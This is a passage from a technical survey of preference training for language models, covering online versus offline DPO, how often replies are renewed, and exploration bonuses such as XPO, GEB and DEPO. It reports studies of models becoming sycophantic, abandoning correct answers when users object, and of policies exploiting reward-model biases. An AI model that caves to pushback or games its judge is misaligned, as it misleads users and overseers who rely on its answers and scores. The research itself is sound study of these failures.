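It is unclear from these higher scores whether the students learned to do something new. On GSM8K, Tülu scored 81.5 after training on replies from Llama 3B, which itself scored 75.7, so Tülu must have solved some problems that Llama 3B did not. But Geng and colleagues compare benchmark scores, not individual replies, and they do not show how often the starting model could have solved the same problems in several attempts.

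Geng and colleagues' results suggest that much of Tülu's gain from weak pairs came from abilities that the pretrained model already had but Tülu's supervised training had left unused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built on the same pretrained model, scores 83.7 on GSM8K, 43.0 on MATH and 78.2 on IFEval. Tülu scores 83.4, 42.6 and 78.6 after DPO on weak pairs. When Geng and colleagues applied delta learning to Meta's model, using its own replies, the average rose by only 0.4 points. The similar scores don't prove that the pretrained model already had these abilities, because Meta's training may have added them too.

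*Olmo 3* offers more direct evidence. Its developers gave the models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. By this measure, the DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model. The developers conclude that DPO extended what the model could solve, rather than just making its occasional successes more frequent. But 32 attempts are too few to show this, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. Making rare successes common would therefore produce the same result. And because Qwen3 32B is stronger at these problems, any new ability could have come from its replies rather than from extrapolation beyond them.

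### What else the pairs pass on

Under Pan and colleagues' formula, whatever the chosen source does relatively more often than the rejected source becomes more likely, whether or not it improves quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in Olmo 3 Instruct. They asked the 7B model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

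Training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models raised the rate to 35%. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so the student had learned a difference between its teachers. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training the student to imitate the chosen replies raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did.

No pair showed a model abandoning a right answer, and only 11 examples in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact. The chosen replies did not agree with users more often in general either. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely connected to the behaviour did not reduce it. The model already gave in sometimes before DPO, so the training strengthened an existing tendency. Still, the experiment shows that fixed pairs can strongly increase a behaviour that none of them contains, and that developers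 may not notice this by reading the data.

Differences in style can have a similar effect. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one could identify the chosen reply from a single irrelevant feature, such as bold type. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's replies and $p_r$ of the rejected source's, the accuracy is

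$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, it is 75%. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only the replies' formatting could rank a randomly picked chosen reply above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

Curci and colleagues replaced the replies in OLMo 2's preference data with replies from pairs of models of different sizes. The original data, which drew on many sources and a judge, raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points. The replacements lowered it by 0.14 points on average, even though the models trained on them learned to rank these pairs more accurately. Other models also gained less from the replacements than from the original data.

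This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where pairs from two Qwen models matched the original data. The two studies used different students and different pairs of models, and neither isolates the cause. Curci and colleagues tested their explanation by drawing replies from nine models without adding a judge. This improved the average for three of the four students, but all the gains were well below those from the original data. They did not directly remove the stylistic differences, so the evidence that these caused the poor results is indirect.

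## How often the replies must be renewed, 2024–2026

Developers can train on fixed pairs, sample new replies at every step, or use one of many schedules in between, such as sampling every ten steps or every few thousand. Sampling is slow, so developers want to know how rarely they can do it. Comparing the intermediate schedules also helps show how much of the online advantage depends on replies being up to date.

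### The online DPO loop

Online DPO repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes several replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or another judge scores them.
3. The best reply to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss on these pairs updates the policy, and the cycle starts again with new replies.

When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, timed the steps, writing the replies took 71.8% of the time, updating the policy 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. To save time, developers can have a copy of the policy write the replies and refresh that copy only every $s$ updates. If $\theta_t$ stands for the policy's parameters after $t$ updates, the replies for the next update come from the policy with parameters

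$$\theta_{t'}, \qquad t' = s\,\lfloor t/s \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $s = 1$, the replies always come from the current policy. With $s = 10$, they come from a policy that is between zero and nine updates old. If $s$ is larger than the total number of updates, the starting model writes every reply, and developers can collect and score all the pairs before training begins. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this last case offline training, or $s = \infty$, and the cases in between semi-online.

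### An AI judge for every new pair

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained a policy fully online. At every step, the policy wrote two replies to a prompt, and a large language model picked the better one. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models they used, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. They compared this method with offline DPO on existing datasets of human choices, and human raters decided which policy's replies were better.

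| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summaries, the offline policy's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept rising. The online policy also wrote longer replies, but raters still scored its replies higher than the offline policy's when they were of similar length.

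The AI judge's choices are closer to fresh labels than a frozen reward model's scores, because the AI judge did not learn its preferences from the old pairs and can penalise a fault that first appears in a new reply. If the original judges were people, its choices are still not strictly fresh labels. But people could hardly have labelled replies fast enough, since the policy needed about 256,000 samples before its behaviour visibly changed.

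To test how much the direct judgments mattered, Guo and colleagues reran online DPO with a frozen reward model based on AI feedback in place of the AI judge. The loss was the same and the samples were equally fresh. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the policy trained on pairs the AI had judged directly. The researchers suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the policy changed, but it may instead have been a weaker judge from the start.

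The size of the AI judge mattered even more. When summaries were compared by a separate model, Gemini Pro, the online policy beat offline DPO in 82.1% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as the judge in training, 46.7% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Training on new replies with a weak judge therefore gave worse results than training on old replies with human labels. The large lead in the table reflects a strong judge as well as new replies.

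### Renewal every 5, 10 or 100 steps

Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$ and kept the judge the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two tasks. For mathematics problems, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For the other task, the existing reward model Athene-RM-8B picked the best and worst replies to each of 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. The table shows accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

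| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 100$) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 5$) | – | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
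| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online reinforcement learning method related to PPO. It compares each reply's score with the average score of a group of replies to the same prompt.

In mathematics, generating new replies every 100 steps ($s = 100$) worked about as well as generating them at every step. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffling the pairs from an online run did no harm. On chat, the researchers found $s = 100$ too unstable. One pass through the 1,000 requests took only 32 steps, so the policy would have trained on the same pairs about three times before getting new ones. With $s = 10$, the Arena-Hard score was lower than with full online training when GPT-4o was the judge, but almost the same with an older judge, GPT-4-1106.

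The starting model wrote all the replies for the offline runs, and the same judge labelled them. Training on this single batch produced 44% to 56% of the gain from online DPO, depending on the test. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, however, it produced only about a quarter of the gain on Arena-Hard.

These runs don't explain why fresh samples help without fresh labels. In this experiment Athene labelled the pairs and did not learn from them, so each new batch contained new information about which replies it preferred. In mathematics, the program checked every new solution against the correct answer. The runs may also differ in more than the amount of renewal, because in some of them the researchers updated DPO's reference model whenever they refreshed the copy that wrote the replies. Updating it weakens the pull towards the starting model. When they left the reference model unchanged in online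 mathematics training, replies could become extremely short and accuracy fell.

Frequent renewal also had side effects. On chat, replies grew longer because Athene scored longer replies higher, so the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of each policy. Online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. In the online and semi-online runs on mathematics, the policy's choice of next words became much less varied.

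### Renewing only the weakest replies

Developers can also save time by replacing only some of the replies in each round. Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr with online DPO on 48,000 prompts. Keeping a random half of the old replies made the results clearly worse. When they instead kept the replies with the highest rewards and replaced the rest, renewing 70% worked about as well as renewing all of them. Renewing 50% was also enough if the loss gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward. Training ran 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast.

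The low-scoring replies were chosen because they had the most room for improvement. In one round, the lower-reward half of the prompts produced 68.6% of the total increase. Some of this was probably chance, since an unusually poor reply is likely to be followed by a better one even if the policy has not changed.

### Ten thousand self-written pairs

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared training on a model's own pairs with training on existing data. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on 10,000 pairs from public datasets. The resulting model then wrote five replies to each prompt in a new set, and a separate judge model, Pair-RM, picked the best and the worst. They trained on these pairs without renewing them. The chat score is from a version of Arena-Hard, and the knowledge score is an average over reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests.

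| Training | Chat | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| DPO on 10,000 public pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| DPO on 100,000 public pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 public pairs, then 1,000 self-written | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 public pairs, then 5,000 self-written | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 public pairs, then 10,000 self-written | 14.6 | 55.32 |

Training on 10,000 pairs of the model's own replies improved chat almost as much as training on 90,000 additional public pairs. The prompts for the model's own replies may have helped, because they all came from the chat dataset UltraFeedback, while nearly two thirds of the public pairs came from Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries.

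The self-written pairs left the knowledge score unchanged. Yu and colleagues think a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge or skills from its own replies, but their larger runs only partly support this. After training on 60,000 self-written pairs, a Llama 3 8B model's knowledge score rose by 0.13 points, compared with 2.57 points from the earlier training on public pairs. A Gemma 2B model, however, gained 0.63 points from its own pairs and 0.57 from the public ones. Higher scores on such tests may not reflect new knowledge, since a model may have become better at using what it had already learned.

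### Better labels without new replies

Some of the benefit of renewing replies may come from the judge rather than the new replies. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline DPO with three rounds of sampling and training, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A large reward model stood in for human judges. For the three-round version, they trained a separate preference model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model as the policy. The three-round version won more often at both sizes, and the separate preference model judged newly generated replies more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward did.

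The researchers then used such a preference model without sampling new replies. Ordinary DPO treats each chosen reply as the certain winner. Their method, DP3O, also uses the preference model's estimate of how likely the chosen reply is to win, so close comparisons influence training less than clear ones. In tests on chat and other tasks, DP3O performed about as well as DPO run in several rounds and took about 42% less training time. The result fits Swamy and colleagues' view that a separate reward model is easier to learn than a good policy. However, DP3O can build the preference model from a different language model, which may add knowledge.

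### When renewal did not help

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found an advantage for offline training using EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. For the offline pairs, the model generated 64 replies to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork scored them. The highest-scoring reply became the chosen one, and a reply scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. For online DPO, the model generated 16 replies per prompt during training, and Skywork scored those too.

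The researchers measured both versions on seven Danish tests of language understanding and knowledge, on which the model averaged 65.0 out of 100 before training. Offline DPO raised the average by about 0.6 points within 200 steps. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. These are test points rather than win rates, so the difference is much smaller than those in the chat experiments.

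Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect a feedback loop in which the online policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. Offline training limits this because the reward model scores only the starting model's replies. They also cite Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO amounts to imitating the chosen replies. That proof assumes the chosen replies are fixed, but here the policy wrote them too.

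A policy can exploit a judge during online training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports online DPO runs with several judges on models with up to 7 billion parameters. When DeBERTa, a small model, judged harmlessness, the trained policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model, as scored by DeBERTa itself. Yet their accuracy on seven general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. Only some runs of the same experiment collapsed. With Skywork, the reward model from the Danish experiment, the loss of ability was milder, and one policy won only 50% to 60% of comparisons.

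The Danish online policy did not get noticeably worse, so a weak or noisy training signal would explain its results at least as well as exploitation. Its smaller number of samples per prompt may have contributed. The external reward model alone cannot be the cause, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one, and online training clearly did better in their study. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call their result suggestive because it covers one online method and one language.

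Afzali and colleagues, who trained large models on labels from small ones, similarly warn that their method may work poorly online unless developers keep updating the small model as the policy changes.

### A research agent trained without online reinforcement learning

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. Online training is especially expensive for such agents because every sampled attempt requires real searches. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 GRPO training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes.

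The researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful attempts by stronger models. The model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

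| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, so online reinforcement learning was not necessary to reach this level. But the agents learned from different data, and OffSeeker had most of its ability after SFT, with DPO adding between 1.0 and 3.9 points. In the researchers' list of competing systems, online reinforcement learning raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points over its SFT version. For DeepDive-9B, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.0. Neither comparison shows how much further online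 training would have improved OffSeeker. The researchers put the search costs of their training at zero, but that figure excludes the searches needed to create the data.

### One round of sampling under the name "offline"

OffSeeker's preference pairs came from its own attempts after SFT, which a judge scored specifically for this training, so the developers sampled from the policy only once. The same procedure appears under different names in several of the other experiments.

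| Experiment | Researchers' term | Who wrote the replies | Renewed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, human datasets | offline | mostly other models | no |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, $s = \infty$ | offline | the starting model | no |
| *CROCO*, main method | offline | the starting model | no |
| *OffSeeker* | offline | the starting model, after SFT | no |
| Yu and colleagues, last stage | online | the starting model, after DPO | no |
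| Lanchantin and colleagues, $s = 10$ | semi-online | a recent policy | every 10 updates |

Yu and colleagues use "online training" for nearly the same procedure that Lanchantin and colleagues call "offline training." Both use one batch of the model's own replies with new labels. Many successes of "offline" DPO come from this kind of training, so they provide little evidence about how well a model can learn from replies it had no part in writing.

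*CROCO* tested that difference by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B. Averaged over seven languages, DPO on aya-3B's pairs in all the languages raised the score by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for EuroLLM-9B's own pairs. But in Danish, aya-3B's pairs raised it more, by 1.7 points compared with 1.1. Aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of which model wrote the replies from the effect of their quality.

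Geng and colleagues' work on Tülu is a clearer case of learning from other models' replies, because Tülu wrote none of the replies in the pairs that improved it.

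## Searching on purpose for unfamiliar replies, 2024–2026

Online methods usually find new replies by sampling from the policy. If the policy writes a particular reply once in 10,000 tries on average, a batch of 16 samples has a 0.16% chance of containing it, and even 10,000 samples have only a 63% chance. A reply that is never sampled gets no label, so the policy can learn that the reply is good only by generalising from others.

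Ordinary sampling can reach a rare reply if each small step towards it earns more reward, as in Tajwar and colleagues' bandit problem. A model searching for a proof that depends on one unusual idea may earn no such partial rewards. Researchers call ordinary sampling *passive exploration*, and since 2024 several groups have tried to replace it with methods that deliberately favour unfamiliar replies.

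### A case where online DPO learns nothing

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail even when the judge labels every new pair. Their example has two possible replies, with rewards of 1 and ½. The reference model writes the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about four in a million when $\beta = 0.01$. In each round the policy writes two replies and the judge compares them. As long as both are the worse reply, the judge compares that reply with itself. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so it provides no signal for changing the policy.

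With $\beta = 0.01$, this has about a 37% chance of continuing for 134,000 rounds. Yet the ideal policy for the same objective would write the better reply almost every time, because half a point of reward multiplies that reply's relative probability by $e^{50}$.

The proof assumes that the learner keeps its starting policy whenever the loss is tied, and that the KL penalty is weak, with $\beta$ below about 0.087. At $\beta = 0.05$, the proof covers only six rounds.

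### A bonus for leaving familiar replies

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO by one term. In each round, the current policy writes one reply to a prompt and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y_i$. The judge picks the better one, and the pair joins the dataset. The next policy minimises

$$\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell_{\text{DPO}} \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

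The second sum is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. This sum falls when the reference model's typical replies become less likely, so it moves probability towards other replies.

The bonus applies a principle from reinforcement learning called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The learner assumes untested options are as good as the data allow. When it tries one, it either earns a high reward or uses the new data to correct its estimate.

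The formula for the best policy shows why lowering familiar replies amounts to optimism. Rearranged, it reads

$$\beta \log Z = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The left side is the value of the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. If the reward of a familiar reply is already known, a policy that gives that reply a lower probability implies a higher value, which is possible only if some other reply is much better. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus therefore favours those that imply much better replies remain to be found.

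Suppose the reference model writes A and B about half the time each and C once in 10,000 tries. The replies share no features, and the judge has compared only A with B. The DPO loss then does not determine the probability of C, so online DPO may never sample C. The bonus shifts probability to C, and the policy soon produces it. If C then loses its comparisons, the DPO loss makes it rare again. If there were a thousand unfamiliar replies instead of just C, however, the bonus would not indicate which to try first.

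### The guarantee and what it requires

The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on a quantity called *coverability*. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can produce and $\mu$ can be any distribution over replies. Song and colleagues' global coverage uses the same ratio with the reference model in place of $\mu$. In the example with two replies, that ratio reaches about 268,000. Coverability is at most 2, because an even split between the two replies covers every policy well. If $\Pi$ contained a million policies that each always wrote a different reply, coverability would be at least a million.

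After $T$ rounds, the best policy found so far falls short of the ideal by at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

ignoring further logarithms. Here $R$ is the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of available policies, and $V$ limits how far they may move from the reference model, with $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})| \le V/\beta$ for every reply. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The bound has no term for how well the reference model covers good replies, which is the main advance over the theory of online DPO. The factor $e^{2R}$ makes it weak when rewards vary widely. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different way of sampling the replies to compare, with a bound that grows only polynomially in all the model's parameters.

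XPO's guarantee assumes fresh labels in every round, from a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It also assumes that the ideal policy is in $\Pi$ and that each round finds the exact minimum. The bonus makes this minimum hard to find even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to increase as $\beta$ shrinks, and online DPO most needs improvement when $\beta$ is small.

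"Exploratory Preference Optimization" describes its algorithm, XPO, as able to explore "beyond the support of the initial model". Strictly, the support includes every reply with a probability above zero, and the limit $V$ rules out any reply outside it. The theorem therefore covers replies that the starting model could write but practically never would. Producing these is still the most demanding meaning of "better than the data", and the proof shows that a policy can learn to do it from comparisons alone if the search is directed and the judge is reliable.

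### Small gains in the first tests

The first version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that the conference version omits. The researchers trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and a preference model as the judge. Their method, XPO, adds a bonus for exploration. It scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. It also led by 27.2 to 24.9 on Arena-Hard and by 76.0 to 72.9 on GSM8K. The researchers warn that chat results can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead on either AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

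The experiment also departed from the theory. Both replies in each pair came from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues say this can stop XPO from exploring properly, and the bonus was switched off in the third round. An existing model trained on the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). Sampling more replies may therefore be a competitive alternative to adding a bonus.

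*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) identifies a flaw in the theory behind some similar bonuses. Methods with these bonuses train a reward model both to fit the comparisons and to make the value of the best policy as high as possible. The paper proves that, with the usual KL penalty, this leads to the same policies as training without the bonus. Adding the same constant to every reply's reward raises the value without changing the predicted comparisons or the best policy. With several other penalties, the bonus favours replies that the reference model already writes often. The practical versions, including XPO's, contain approximations that avoid the problem.

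Li and colleagues then designed GEB, a family of bonuses guaranteed to favour replies that the reference model rarely produces. They compared the methods over three rounds by how often the trained model's replies beat its starting model's.

| Starting model | DPO in rounds | XPO | GEB (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 73.1% | 72.4% | 74.3–75.0% |

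XPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on one of the two models. GEB scored highest on both, but by less than 3 points, and its replies were hardly more varied in wording than DPO's.

A second experiment produced larger gains. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen 2.5 7B solved within two attempts. A program checked the answers to the remaining 12,000, and each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. The trained models had 16 attempts at each test problem. On OlympiadBench, the DPO model solved 57.8% and the GEB models 64.6% to 65.8%. On AIME 2025, the DPO model solved 23.2% and the GEB models 28.2% to 29.5%. This supports the idea that a bonus helps most when ordinary sampling seldom succeeds. But the training problems may not have been very hard for Qwen, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails twice in a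 row 81% of the time.

### Measuring novelty inside the model

A bonus that only lowers familiar replies treats all unfamiliar ones alike. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead measure how much a reply differs from others. They average the model's hidden states over all the tokens of a reply and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, $h$. The novelty of a reply, given earlier replies $h_1, h_2, \dots$, is

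$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how often earlier replies have pointed in each direction, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, every reply's hidden state has length 1, and 99 earlier replies all lie in one direction. Another reply in that direction has a novelty of 0.01, and one at right angles to it has a novelty of 1. Two solutions that differ only in wording should have similar hidden states, so the second has little novelty. A solution that uses a different method should have more.

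The researchers first used this measure without training. They sampled a large pool of replies to each problem, picked the most novel ones one at a time, and counted how many a program had to check before it found a correct one. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this was over 50% more efficient than picking at random on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. The smallest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states capture less of what distinguishes one reply from another.

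They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and added the novelty bonus to the reward for a correct answer. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a plain GRPO model did with 256. Its replies to a set of mathematics problems also tended to be less likely under the starting model, whereas plain GRPO made them more likely. A simpler method, which gives a larger reward to correct replies that are unlikely under the current policy, did slightly better on AIME with fewer than 64 attempts and worse with more. Since a program checked every answer during training, these results don't show how the bonus would work with a judge that can be wrong.

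### DEPO: a bonus from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues brought this measure into preference training in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They argue that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the policy's current replies, which past comparisons may hardly cover. As a result, after a few unfavourable labels, the policy may stop producing a kind of reply for many rounds, even if some of the best replies are of that kind.

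Their method, DEPO, keeps track of what the judge has already compared. Each pair has a feature list $\psi$, the difference between its two replies' averaged hidden states. The uncertainty about a pair is

$$b = \gamma\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where $\gamma$ keeps the typical size of $b$ stable between rounds. If most past pairs differed in length and few in tone, $b$ is small for a pair that differs only in length and large for one that differs in tone. The bonus is the average of

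$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y) - \log \rho(y')] + b\big)$$

with $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from a sampling policy that the developers refresh at intervals. Without $b$, this would be the policy's own estimate of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. Adding $b$ turns it into an optimistic estimate, and training raises the bonus while also fitting the recorded comparisons.

Computing the average exactly would require many extra samples, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with stored pairs. The hidden states come from a frozen model, so $b$ is a fixed number for each stored pair and can change only how strongly that pair affects training. Because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, a larger $b$ can either strengthen or weaken this effect. The method as implemented therefore follows the optimism principle only loosely.

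The theory also has a gap. For $d$ features, Zhang and colleagues bound the regret over $T$ rounds of exploration by about $d\sqrt{T}$ in general. If the comparisons vary by at least $\gamma_0$ in every direction, they give a bound of about $\sqrt{dT/\gamma_0}$ and present it as an improvement. But they also assume that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $\gamma_0$ can be at most $1/d$. The second bound is therefore never smaller than the first, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

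The experiments compared DEPO with online DPO, XPO and POPO (another method with an exploration bonus) after three rounds each. The chat scores are for a Llama 3 8B model. The programming columns give the share of LiveCodeBench problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt, after training on pairs of replies ranked by how many test cases each passed.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy programs | Medium programs | Hard programs |
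|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO in rounds | 36.1 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO came first in every column. Its lead was clearest on easy and medium programs and almost vanished on hard ones, where good replies should be rarest and exploration most useful. Online DPO without any bonus produced most of the gain over the starting model, except on easy programs.

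DEPO's advantage over DPO depended on tuning. On held-out prompts, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 72.5%. Doubling the bonus weight lowered DEPO's win rate to 72.4%, and cutting the weight to a tenth of its original value lowered it to 72.2%. DEPO also worked better when both replies in a pair came from the current policy than when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference model. XPO's theory calls for one reply from the reference model, but that reply may be so much worse that the policy learns little from the comparison.

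### Nonsense and errors of the judge

Most unfamiliar text is worthless, and a novelty bonus rewards it along with the good ideas. When Tuyls and colleagues sampled their pool at a high temperature, which makes word choices more random, picking novel replies no longer helped. They suspect that incoherent replies looked novel without being correct.

A reliable judge would reject such replies, though some labels would be wasted on them. It is worse if the judge scores some of them highly. Reward models are least reliable on replies unlike their training data, which is how over-optimisation arises, and an exploration bonus directs the policy to those replies. A policy that samples passively might never come across the error. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without the policy exploiting the judge's errors when no program can check the answers.

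The chat experiments provide little evidence about the danger because they used reward or preference models instead of people. Zhang and colleagues computed their win rates with the same preference model that had labelled the training pairs, so if the policy had learned to exploit a fault in that model, the result would have counted as an improvement. AlpacaEval 2 uses a different language model as its judge, but that model may share some of the same faults.

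### The price of fresh labels

An exploration bonus is meant to make each label more informative, so it is most useful when labels are expensive. Scoring the replies with a frozen reward model trained on the original pairs would defeat this purpose, because the scores would add no new information about the judges' preferences.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report by far the largest reduction in labels. Working with Gemma models at Google DeepMind, they updated the reward model and the policy continually as new choices arrived. The reward model estimated its own uncertainty, which they used to direct exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline training on 200,000. They expect a million labels to match a billion offline, but this extrapolates the offline results to 5,000 times as many labels. The tenfold reduction also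 results from several changes made together, including the move from offline to online training, so it doesn't measure what directed exploration contributes by itself.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) suggests that a bonus may be unnecessary. It proves that under KL regularisation, a learner can sample according to its current best estimates and its total loss from imperfect choices will grow only with $\log T$, as in the best earlier results for optimistic methods. In its experiments, this approach performed about as well as more elaborate ones.

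This need not contradict Xie and colleagues' example. The guarantee for greedy sampling covers how losses grow over rounds at a fixed KL penalty, while the example shows how long learning can take as the penalty shrinks. A strong penalty keeps the ideal policy close to the reference model, so ordinary sampling produces most of the replies needed to learn it. The first XPO experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which is outside the range where the proof shows that online DPO fails, although the experiment's rewards may have been on a different scale from the proof's.

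## Whether sampling and scoring leads beyond the starting model, 2025–2026

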